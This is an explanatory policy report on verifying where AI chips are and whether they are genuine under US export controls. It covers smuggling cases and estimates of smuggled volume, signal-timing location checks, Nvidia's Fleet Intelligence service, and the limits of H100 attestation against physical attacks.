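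McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, puts more weight on who the buyer was. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity and about three weeks after the United States barred sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers then, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars of chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

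If Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company, that company could have controlled a chip even while the chip sat in its declared Malaysian data centre with its firmware unaltered. Seals and trackers would not have revealed this. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire says that Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

Inspection has a mixed record in smaller cases too. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required its staff to visit the site and confirm that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China.

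### Trackers hidden from the holder

US authorities have responded to dishonest buyers by secretly putting location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips, according to an August 2025 Reuters report carried in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). They used the trackers only in shipments already under investigation. The trackers were hidden, whereas a shipper puts a bolt seal in plain view so that carriers can check it and thieves know it is there.

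US authorities were already placing trackers in export-controlled shipments in 1985, when the Customs Service intercepted a crate of equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and installed one under a search warrant. Reuters's sources say that investigators now sometimes rely on administrative approval and sometimes get a judge's warrant, which makes the results easier to use in a criminal trial. BIS is typically involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may be too. A company that isn't under suspicion may be told about the tracker and agree to it, or may never know.

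Hiding a tracker makes sense when an adversary controls the goods, because that person may tamper with a visible one. But the adversary may still find it. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they routinely checked diverted servers for trackers, and a third person had seen pictures of other resellers removing them. An affidavit in a separate US case quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker. Once the holder is searching for a tracker, its position is weaker evidence of where the goods are, and a lost signal may mean either that the battery died or that the holder found the device.

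Hidden trackers are probably still worthwhile for investigations, because they can reveal a route or support a prosecution even if they work in only some shipments. Traffickers also lose time if they have to search every server. But how often the trackers have worked does not appear to be public, and Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used them or when they started. Hidden trackers would also be a poor basis for routine verification, because buyers would expect a tracker if every exported server had to contain one.

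Manufacturers have reasons to distance themselves from secret tracking. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia told Reuters, in the version of the story published by The Nation, that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. Weeks earlier, China's cyberspace regulator had summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained "backdoors", which the company denied. Unlike a thief or haulier, a state that distrusts a device can bar it from the country.

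### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody knows the total, and the published estimates come with wide ranges. Those compiled by Epoch AI for chips smuggled to China are:

| Number of chips | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

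The ranges are 90% intervals, meaning the estimators think there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside. The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for part of its own model.

Because newer chips are more powerful, Epoch AI also expresses the total as the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only chips physically taken into China, not those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

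Epoch AI reached this figure using two models. The first starts with indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales up to account for undiscovered cases. Its median is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by how much each one sells, and gives 700,000. The two results roughly agree, as expected, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and enter the grey market.

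The weak point is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that investigators have found 150,000 diverted chips. The implied total depends almost entirely on this guess:

- 80% detected: 187,500 chips
- 25% detected: 600,000 chips
- 10% detected: 1.5 million chips

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about 130,000 of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. If the Megaspeed chips turned up in a warehouse in Malaysia, that total would fall by nearly a third. Feldgoise describes the known schemes as a minimum for the amount of smuggling, but Epoch AI calls its tally neither a ceiling nor a floor, because most of the allegations remain unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. That caution about the tally seems right,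 although Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that the true total is higher.

Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling that doesn't depend on catching anyone. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If AI servers made up the whole $3.2 billion gap, it would represent about 107,000 chips at $30,000 each. As with comparing a seal number at both ends of a journey, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not what. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but a sixfold difference is hard to dismiss.

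Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026. Senators asked him repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and, according to McGuire, did not get a clear answer. McGuire wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. For containers arriving by sea, US customs officials receive the seal numbers before loading, so they don't have to reconstruct the equivalent list afterwards.

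## Checking a chip's location by signal timing

Sales records show which data centre a chip was meant to reach, but not where it is during the years it may stay in service. A verifier can check the chip's current location by timing its replies to messages sent over the internet. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out an early version of this method, called ping-based location verification. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared the method with other approaches and assessed whether it was worth the money. CSET prefers it to nearly all the alternatives but thinks its shortcomings have received too little attention.

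### How the timing works

The method needs landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places. IAPS expects them to be mostly private machines in data centres that belong to cloud providers or large telecommunications firms. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and sends back the result.
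3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be new each time so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows which chip's key produced the reply. In IAPS's simplified description, the chip sends the first message, which contains the current time, but IAPS notes that either side can start. If the server starts, the chip doesn't need an accurate clock, which is useful because a thousandth of a second matters here.

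The calculation is short:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second and through a vacuum at about 300,000. If a reply takes 2 milliseconds (0.002 seconds), the limits are:

- Fibre: 200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 km
- Vacuum: 300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 km

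The fibre figure gives a tighter limit on distance, but it holds only if the whole route is fibre. A verifier who can't be sure of that should use the vacuum figure, since no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum.

| Round-trip time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Area inside the fibre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | 31,000 km² |
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | 126,000 km² |
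| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | 3.1 million km² |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | 12.5 million km² |

Replies take longer than the distance alone requires because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. The server can't separate these delays from travel time, so it counts them as distance. If signing takes one millisecond, for example, the fibre limit grows by 100 km.

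### What fast and slow replies show

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby. If a signed reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip that signed it was within 300 km of the server, whatever the state of the network. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the chip could be far away or nearby on a congested connection.

Delaying a chip's replies can therefore make the chip look farther away, but not nearer. The delay only widens the area where the chip might be. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that a very large area, or one that includes an adversary's territory, would itself be suspicious.

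Using several landmark servers can narrow the area where a chip might be. If two servers 300 km apart each receive a reply after 2 milliseconds, then at fibre speed the chip is within 200 km of both. It must be where the two circles overlap, an area of about 18,000 square kilometres, or a seventh of either circle. If something delays the reply to one server by another millisecond, that server's limit rises to 300 km and the overlap, which still contains the chip, triples to about 54,000 square kilometres. Another server in a different direction could shrink the area again.

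How much delay a verifier can tolerate depends on which locations it needs to rule out. In an example that Grunewald gave Transformer, a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, and a quick reply to a server at a known location shows that it isn't much farther away. If the server is in Singapore, more than 2,000 km from mainland China, a reply in less than 13 milliseconds rules out mainland China even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. That limit leaves plenty of room for delays from indirect cables and slow equipment. It would be hard to use the same server to show that the chip was in Malaysia rather than Singapore, because the two countries are about a kilometre apart at the narrowest point, and a kilometre of fibre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip.

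IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is outside restricted countries and reliably locating any chip anywhere. It thinks a feature for showing that chips are outside restricted countries is probably worth adding as soon as possible, and it uses real measurements of internet delays to illustrate how this could work for Japan and China. Reliably locating any chip still has several unresolved difficulties.

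A verifier can get a tighter estimate of a chip's location by assuming that messages travel at speeds typical of real networks, which are well below the physical maximum. But if the connection isn't typical, the estimate may exclude the chip's true location. An estimate based on the physical maximum is looser but doesn't assume a typical connection, so it is a better basis for an accusation.

Signal timing locates the key that signed the reply. This gives the chip's location only if the key has never left the chip, so the result is only as trustworthy as the hardware that protects the key. If someone extracted the key, a device near a landmark server could use it to answer as the chip while the chip was in another country.

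IAPS warns that deciding where to put the landmark servers is not trivial, and that the operator would have to revise the network as internet traffic changes. A region with few servers would have looser limits on where a chip could be, even if every chip there was where its owner said it was.

### Other ways to locate a chip

CSET reviewed five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and timing. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET judged that only timing and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Every other method falls short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

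In the table below, the accuracy figures for the three kinds of geolocation come from IAPS, and the comments on inspections draw on Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | How the verifier learns the location | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The device calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it | About 3 to 100 m | Easy to falsify, and reception is poor indoors |
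| Network-based | The device reports nearby phone masts, wifi routers or its internet address | About 50 to 500 m in most cities | Relies on insecure public systems |
| Timing | Landmark servers time the chip's replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs a network of servers |
| Video inspection | Someone on site shows the hardware on camera | What the camera shows | Easier to stage or fake than a visit |
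| Physical inspection | An inspector visits | The building | Expensive and labour-intensive |

Signal timing is the least precise of the three geolocation methods, but it has practical advantages over the other two. False signals can mislead GPS in a data centre as they can on a truck, and IAPS estimates that this would cost an attacker as little as $200. AI Frontiers points out that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. Network-based methods typically require at least an extra antenna on the chip. With timing, the verifier's own server takes the measurement, and IAPS thinks chips probably need no new hardware for it.

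IAPS thinks GPS and network-based methods are probably secure enough for a holder who is very worried about being caught, such as an international company under strict supervision. That might describe a large cloud provider, but not a shell company that plans to disappear after re-exporting the chips.

The non-geolocation methods that CSET rejected are similarly weak because the holder supplies most of the evidence. Mailing in a chip shows that the sender has it, but not where it is kept the rest of the year. An inventory tool helps an honest company that has lost track of its equipment, but is much less useful for checking a dishonest one.

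A physical inspection can establish exactly which building the hardware is in, which signal timing can't, but timing checks can be repeated more often. Replicas can also fool an inspector who relies on appearance. Those in the alleged Super Micro scheme could look convincing on a shelf, but they couldn't sign a challenge with the missing chips' keys, so a timing check would have found either no reply from the missing servers or a reply from too far away. An inspector visiting a data centre would therefore benefit from asking the machines in the room for signed replies as well as reading their labels.

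Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking by timing first, then using a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. They consider on-site inspections too costly for routine use and best reserved for high-risk exports. CSET also recommends physical inspections to follow up leads.

### What CSET found about cost

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed its criteria, signal timing and physical inspections. For each scenario, the researchers modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing.

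Such a one-sided result is more convincing than an average, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers move, and a conclusion that depended on one estimate would be fragile. The result still depends on the range of scenarios and on the model that links spending to detection. Counting detected chips also favours timing somewhat, because a detection by timing may only be a lead that somebody has to investigate, while an inspector is already in the building and can start asking questions.

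The difference arises because inspectors have to travel to each site for every check, while a timing check takes only an exchange of messages once the landmark servers are running. CSET expects the advantage of timing to grow in the long term, as more chips enter service.

Sources agree less about the total cost. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of four AI servers. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which suggests a higher figure. The IAPS estimate covers only showing that chips are not in restricted countries, and $1 million over several years would not pay for many investigators. In a system that produces leads for people to follow up, the servers may well cost less than the investigators.

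CSET expects location checks to give BIS leads when chips turn up outside their intended locations. Those leads could also help BIS write more targeted rules. CSET also expects that smugglers would have to spend money on evading the checks, and that some might give up. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one.

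### How accurate timing can be

Signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill that would require location checks, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). The two figures needn't conflict, since CSET's is a best case, and both are towards the lower end of IAPS's range.

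Confirming that a chip is within 20 miles (32 km) of a single server is demanding. At fibre speed, the whole exchange, including the signing, would have to take no more than about a third of a millisecond. The server would need to be near the data centre and have a fast connection to it. Even then, the chip could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore.

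Signal timing is usually precise enough to enforce a ban on exports to a whole country, especially when the declared location is far from the border, but it is too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring data centres. If the owner of H200s licensed for China passed them to another company across town, the reply times might hardly change, so somebody would have to visit to check.

Some imprecision in the location check suits the chips' owners. IAPS stresses that its proposal would let them make verifiable claims about a chip's approximate location without invasive monitoring, and the Heritage Foundation adds that the check needs no customer data. A data-centre company that would object to a GPS receiver in every server might accept a check that shows only that its chips are somewhere in southern Malaysia.

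Security also matters more than accuracy if the chip's holder is determined to cheat. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. IAPS thinks that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could manipulate the results, but that the checks would probably dissuade most people from trying. It recommends combining the checks with a central register of each chip's identity, buyer and installed location. This would make large-scale cheating much harder and, in IAPS's view, probably impractical for most adversaries other than states.

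### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence estimates location

Nvidia already offers software that uses timing, though more loosely. It announced the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional way for data-centre operators to monitor their GPUs. The service depends on a program that the customer installs, and Nvidia said in the announcement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

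The program, called an agent, runs on each server and sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service, including their temperature, power use, workload and errors. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can check what it collects. Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the cloud service checks that the GPUs are genuine and unaltered. According to Nvidia, each GPU produces signed measurements of its own state, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

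Fleet Intelligence locates a GPU by combining the data from the server with communication delays and other technical measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delays are between the GPU and Nvidia's own servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which draws on a Reuters report, says the result can indicate the country and is about as accurate as looking up an internet address. That would be accurate enough to detect that a server had moved from Malaysia to China, but it is much less accurate than CSET's best case.

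The dashboard also has a second kind of location record. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that customers can assign machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country. A new machine appears as unassigned until somebody chooses a zone for it. The holder therefore declares the zone, much as Indian exporters type in entries when they seal a container. The zone is useful to a verifier mainly for comparison with the measured delays.

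Coverage depends on the generation of the chip:

| Generation | Examples | Fleet Intelligence | Attestation through the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Not listed | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

The gap at Hopper matters because it affects the H200s that BIS may now license for China. The service can monitor a Hopper GPU's health but can't cryptographically confirm which GPU is reporting. The limit seems to be in the service, not the chip, because the H100 can produce signed reports, and Transformer describes research by Grunewald that demonstrated the timing method on H100s.

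Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs. Nvidia didn't say how many of its GPUs were in service, so the percentage covered can't be calculated. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia is also continuing to visit customers' sites after delivery, in addition to using the software.

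Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The holder installs the agent and enrols the machines. This is weaker than the exchange IAPS proposed, unless the GPU itself signs each timed reply, because the holder controls the server that runs the agent. If a company bought 1,000 servers and enrolled only 900, its dashboard would show nothing wrong, and only someone with the sales records could tell that 100 were missing.

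Users have their own reasons to want the tool, an advantage that electronic seals lacked. Fleet Intelligence is free and warns operators about overheating and failing hardware, which can be expensive. The cloud company Lambda used an early version and praised its alerts and reports, which are unrelated to export controls. Shipping lines put trackers on their own containers for much the same reason.

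### Compared with tracking a container

A landmark server, like a fixed RFID reader at a port gate, stays in a known place outside the control of whoever holds the tracked item. The reader can only read tags within a few metres of the gate, but a landmark server can time signals exchanged with a chip hundreds of kilometres away. It can also repeat the check the next day without anyone moving the chip past a checkpoint.

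The chip also responds to the verifier's signal itself, using a key it holds, so nobody has to attach a separate tag. A container's tracker can be separated from the goods, but this is much less of a problem for chips because separating a key from its chip should be much harder than unfastening a seal's cable. The verifier still has to match the chip's identity to a sale.

Unlike a battery-powered container tracker, a chip cannot respond to timing checks while it is unplugged. These checks would therefore have missed the alleged Super Micro shipments in transit. They could have revealed a problem later, when thousands of servers failed to respond from Southeast Asia, but only if someone had set a deadline for their first responses.

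Once a chip is in service, the verifier has to decide how long it can go without reporting before that becomes suspicious. IAPS lists several warning signs: a chip has never reported, it has stopped reporting, its position can't be estimated, or it appears to be somewhere impossible, such as the middle of the Pacific. A lasting change in a chip's usual reply time may mean that somebody has moved it or that the data centre has changed its internet connection.

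Most chips that don't respond will have an innocent reason. Chips fail, operators switch off servers for maintenance, and some owners keep their clusters off the internet for security. If 0.1% of 100,000 chips were silent on a given day for such reasons, the verifier would have 100 cases to resolve. A truck with a silent tracker may be getting farther away by the minute, but the verifier can reasonably give a data centre days to explain, because servers are heavy and an operator who really had a power cut can switch them back on and let the chips respond.

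IAPS compares chip checks with the registers that mobile networks use to turn away stolen phones. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a phone is not much use without a network, while a smuggled AI chip can keep working in a private data centre without ever contacting a landmark server. The Chip Security Act wouldn't change that, since according to the CAIS Action Fund the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. A missed check would count against the company responsible for the chip, if that company still existed.

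Even when a chip replies promptly from the right place, a timing check can't identify who is using it. Cloud companies rent out their hardware over the internet, so a customer in Shenzhen could run a model on a GPU in Malaysia while every timing check came back normal. Nvidia is addressing remote use separately by applying the US Commerce Department's new remote-access rules across its worldwide business.

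## Checking a chip's identity and firmware

A timing check locates a chip only if the key that signed the reply belongs to the declared chip and the chip is running the firmware its maker intended. Attestation is meant to establish both.

Nvidia designed its version for cloud customers. A hospital that rents GPUs, for example, may not want the cloud company's staff to read patient records while the GPUs process them. Confidential computing isolates such data inside the processor, even from the machine's owner. Before uploading anything, the hospital can use attestation to confirm that the GPU is genuine and has this protection switched on. An export verifier needs similar assurance about a chip in someone else's building.

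The H100 is the best documented example. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gives Nvidia's own account. Most of the system is proprietary, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs more of the design from observations of a running H100.

### A secret key in place of a number

Each H100 has a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Nvidia burns the private key permanently into fuses on the chip and keeps the public key. Nertney says Nvidia destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture, and Gu and colleagues say only one security processor on the GPU can read the copy on the chip.

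Anyone who checks a bolt seal reads its number and could have it put on another bolt. Someone who checks a chip sees only its signature on one message, which does not help them sign another.

| Device | What the verifier receives | Could an onlooker reuse it? | How to confirm that the device is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt seal | A printed number | Yes | Examine the seal |
| ISO 18185 e-seal | An unsigned radio message | Yes | Recover the seal and send it to the manufacturer |
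| GPU with attestation | A signed answer to a new random number | No | Check the signature, from any distance |

Motorola wanted something like this for e-seals in 2004, and one objection was the likely price. Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon describes a similar problem in Semiconductor Engineering. In 2020 he looked at the cost of adding location tracking to Infineon's chips, with the final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms, and found that it would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon instead relied on factory-installed keys, which let customers confirm a chip's origin without a paper trail. Even several times that extra $3 would hardly matter for a $30,000 AI chip.

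A valid signature doesn't show who made the chip, so Nvidia also issues each GPU a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a GPU it manufactured. The verifier can look up the certificate using an identifier embedded in the chip.

Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates on the H100. The lowest covers the key that signs attestation reports, and the next covers the chip's permanent identity key. The top three cover the authority that issued the chip's identity, the chip model, and Nvidia's root authority, on which the whole chain depends. These three come from the driver, which is software on the owner's machine. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy instead.

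The verifier also queries an Nvidia service to check whether any of the certificates has been revoked. If Nvidia learned that someone had obtained a chip's private key, it could revoke the certificate, and later checks would fail. The chip could still do ordinary work, because the H100 also runs with confidential computing switched off.

These checks depend on Nvidia protecting the keys and certificates. A buyer who trusts an H100's certificate is also trusting Nvidia's account of what happened to the spare copies of the key. For similar reasons, ISO 17712 requires an accredited auditor to inspect a seal manufacturer's factory.

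### Secure boot and measurement

Secure boot means that a chip runs only firmware signed by its maker. The H100 checks its firmware in stages each time it starts. Gu and colleagues describe the order, based partly on a forum post by an Nvidia engineer:

1. Permanent code in the chip checks the firmware of the first security processor. On some boards, a separate controller checks it as well.
2. That processor checks the signature on the initial firmware for the system processor, which manages the GPU.
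3. The initial firmware loads the system processor's main firmware and checks that too.
4. The system processor then starts another security processor, which appears to produce the attestation reports.

The permanent code matters most because every later check depends on it. Gu and colleagues couldn't observe the last handover, which takes place inside the hardware. Nertney says once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

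A signature shows that Nvidia issued the firmware, but not that it is the right version. Suppose Nvidia releases one version in March, finds a security flaw and releases a corrected version in June. Both versions have valid signatures. To let a verifier tell them apart, the chip measures its firmware by calculating a hash, a short value that changes completely if even one character of the firmware changes. The verifier can compare this hash with the one for the June version.

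At each full reset, the H100 uses its permanent secret and certain firmware measurements to derive the key that signs the report. This key stays the same across resets unless that firmware changes. The identity key then signs a certificate for the derived key, which ties the report to both the chip and its firmware.

### The signed report

An attestation check works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
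2. The GPU puts the number in a report with its measurements and signs the report.
3. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the random number.
4. The verifier obtains Nvidia's signed list of expected measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
5. Whoever requested the check receives the result and decides what to do about it.

As in a timing check, the random number shows that the answer is new. A verifier that checked a million chips every day for five years would use about 1.8 billion random numbers. The chance that any two of them matched would be about 1 in 200 billion billion, so recording old reports would be useless for passing future checks.

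The H100's report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate true-or-false results for steps such as reading the report and checking the signatures on the reference values, so a verifier can see more than an overall pass or fail. This detail matters to an investigator because a revoked certificate is much more suspicious than a driver that the service doesn't recognise.

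A genuine chip can fail attestation for innocent reasons. In an advisory on Hopper GPUs, Nvidia describes a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels so that the GPU can stay in service. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and drivers before version r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so a properly repaired GPU could fail. Under daily checks, one such GPU would fail about 30 times a month until its operator updated the driver, so an agency that counted failed checks rather than failed chips would greatly overestimate how many chips were failing.

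Nertney describes a policy step that lets the verifier accept known mismatches. This reduces false alarms, but somebody has to decide which mismatches are harmless, and accepting too many could hide a real change.

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which makes this comparison for Fleet Intelligence, also issues a signed result. Intel offers a service that checks an Nvidia GPU together with the Intel-protected environment on the same server (Intel, 2026). Sites that keep their machines offline can check reports locally, although Nertney warns that these sites' information about revoked certificates may be out of date. Using Intel's service or a local check still requires trusting Nvidia, because its keys underlie the certificates.

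### Which chips support attestation

Nvidia added these protections over several generations:

| Generation | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | The chip authenticates its start-up firmware |
| Turing | T4 | Nvidia also encrypts the firmware |
| Ampere | A100 | A separate controller also checks the firmware |
| Hopper | H100 | Signed attestation reports and confidential computing |
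| Blackwell | B200 | Signed attestation reports and confidential computing |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Attestation, available through Fleet Intelligence |

The first four rows follow Nertney, who calls the H100 the first confidential-computing GPU. The architecture check in *GPU Claims* also accepts Ampere, so some of the software may recognise older chips, but the full process described above starts with Hopper. This leaves a sizeable gap, because smugglers were still moving Ampere A100s in 2024.

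Intel's service supports both the H100 and the B200, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation for Hopper. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combined check of the Blackwell GPU and the protected environment on the server's main processor. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after that check succeeds.

A GPU's generation alone doesn't determine whether it supports attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's system requires data-centre hardware with confidential computing and doesn't cover an ordinary user of a consumer Blackwell card. An inspector who finds consumer cards in a server therefore can't use Nvidia's system to check them.

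Other parts of a rack can have their own identities. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes private keys and certificate chains for components of the switches that connect its GB200 systems. These could help a verifier check a whole installation, but a valid switch certificate does not show whether the right GPUs are connected to the switch.

### Three meanings of "unmodified"

Nvidia describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". For a verifier, "unmodified" could mean that this is the same chip the exporter sold, that the chip is running approved firmware, or that nobody has physically altered it. The difference is easiest to see with particular events:

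| Event | Same chip? | Approved firmware? | Hardware unaltered? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner swaps the chip for another genuine H100 | No | Yes | Yes | A pass, under a different identity |
| Somebody tries to load unsigned firmware | Yes | No | Yes | Secure boot refuses it |
| The chip runs an outdated, signed version | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | The measurements identify the version |
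| Nvidia's repair switches off a memory channel | Yes | Yes | No | A pass or a fail, depending on the driver |
| A technician moves the chip to another server | Yes | Yes | Yes | A pass |

The first row shows why a pass does not establish that a chip is the same one. Every genuine H100 has a valid certificate, so a substitute H100 would also pass. The verifier has to compare the identity in the certificate with a record of the chips sold to that customer, just as a consignee compares a seal's number with the bill of lading. If an exporter sold 8,000 chips and the customer's data centre returned 8,000 valid reports, the totals would match even if 500 of the reports came from chips sold to someone else. Comparing the identities would reveal the 500 missing chips and the 500 unexpected ones.

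Attestation provides good but limited evidence about firmware. "Approved" means the measurements match Nvidia's reference values, which may not be what an export regulator wants. GPU attestation also doesn't cover the AI model or other work the owner runs on the chip.

The check gives mostly indirect evidence of physical alteration. The memory repair showed up because it changed something the chip measures. Opening the server's case, scratching off its labels or moving the GPU to another rack wouldn't change the chip's identity or firmware, so the result of the check would stay the same. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's security design assumes the machine's owner may detach GPUs or remove them from the server. A cloud customer wants the GPU to remain trustworthy after such a move, but an export verifier may want to know that the GPU was moved, which requires a location check or an inspection.

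Nertney goes further, claiming that hardware makers' checks can give a buyer confidence that nobody meaningfully modified the hardware in transit without leaving a detectable change. Such checks would help an honest buyer who runs them when the chips arrive, but they do little for an exporter who suspects the buyer. The claim is too broad if it includes every physical change, because the report can reveal an alteration only if it affects the chip's measurements, its keys or its ability to produce a report.

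### Physical access and the makers' threat models

A threat model lists the dangers a product is meant to withstand. According to Nertney, the H100's includes software attacks and "basic" physical attacks, but excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks and denial of service, such as the machine's owner cutting the power. Attestation can therefore detect a bad report, but can't force a chip to send a report at all.

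In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can undermine the attestation of some commercial processors. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the affected protections are from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and concludes that they can no longer be trusted after such an attack.

AMD responded that it planned no fix, because physical attacks were outside its threat model. After *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise did not change an earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. Nvidia's boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks is harder to apply, because an attack that looks sophisticated when a designer writes the threat model may later become routine.

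The makers' threat model excludes determined physical interference, which is more reasonable for a cloud customer than for an export verifier. A large cloud company restricts entry to its buildings, vets its technicians and would lose business if its customers caught it tampering with their machines. A dishonest buyer controls the building and employs the technicians, so the exclusion leaves out much of what that buyer could do.

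Chipmakers sometimes fix problems that they consider out of scope. For a separate problem that also required physical access, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates released from December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. But the general problem remains. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* reported another attack that affected both Intel and AMD processors.

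Problems on Intel and AMD processors also matter for Nvidia's chips, because confidential computing on the H100 depends on a protected environment on the server's main processor. Gu and colleagues warn that a compromise of that environment effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

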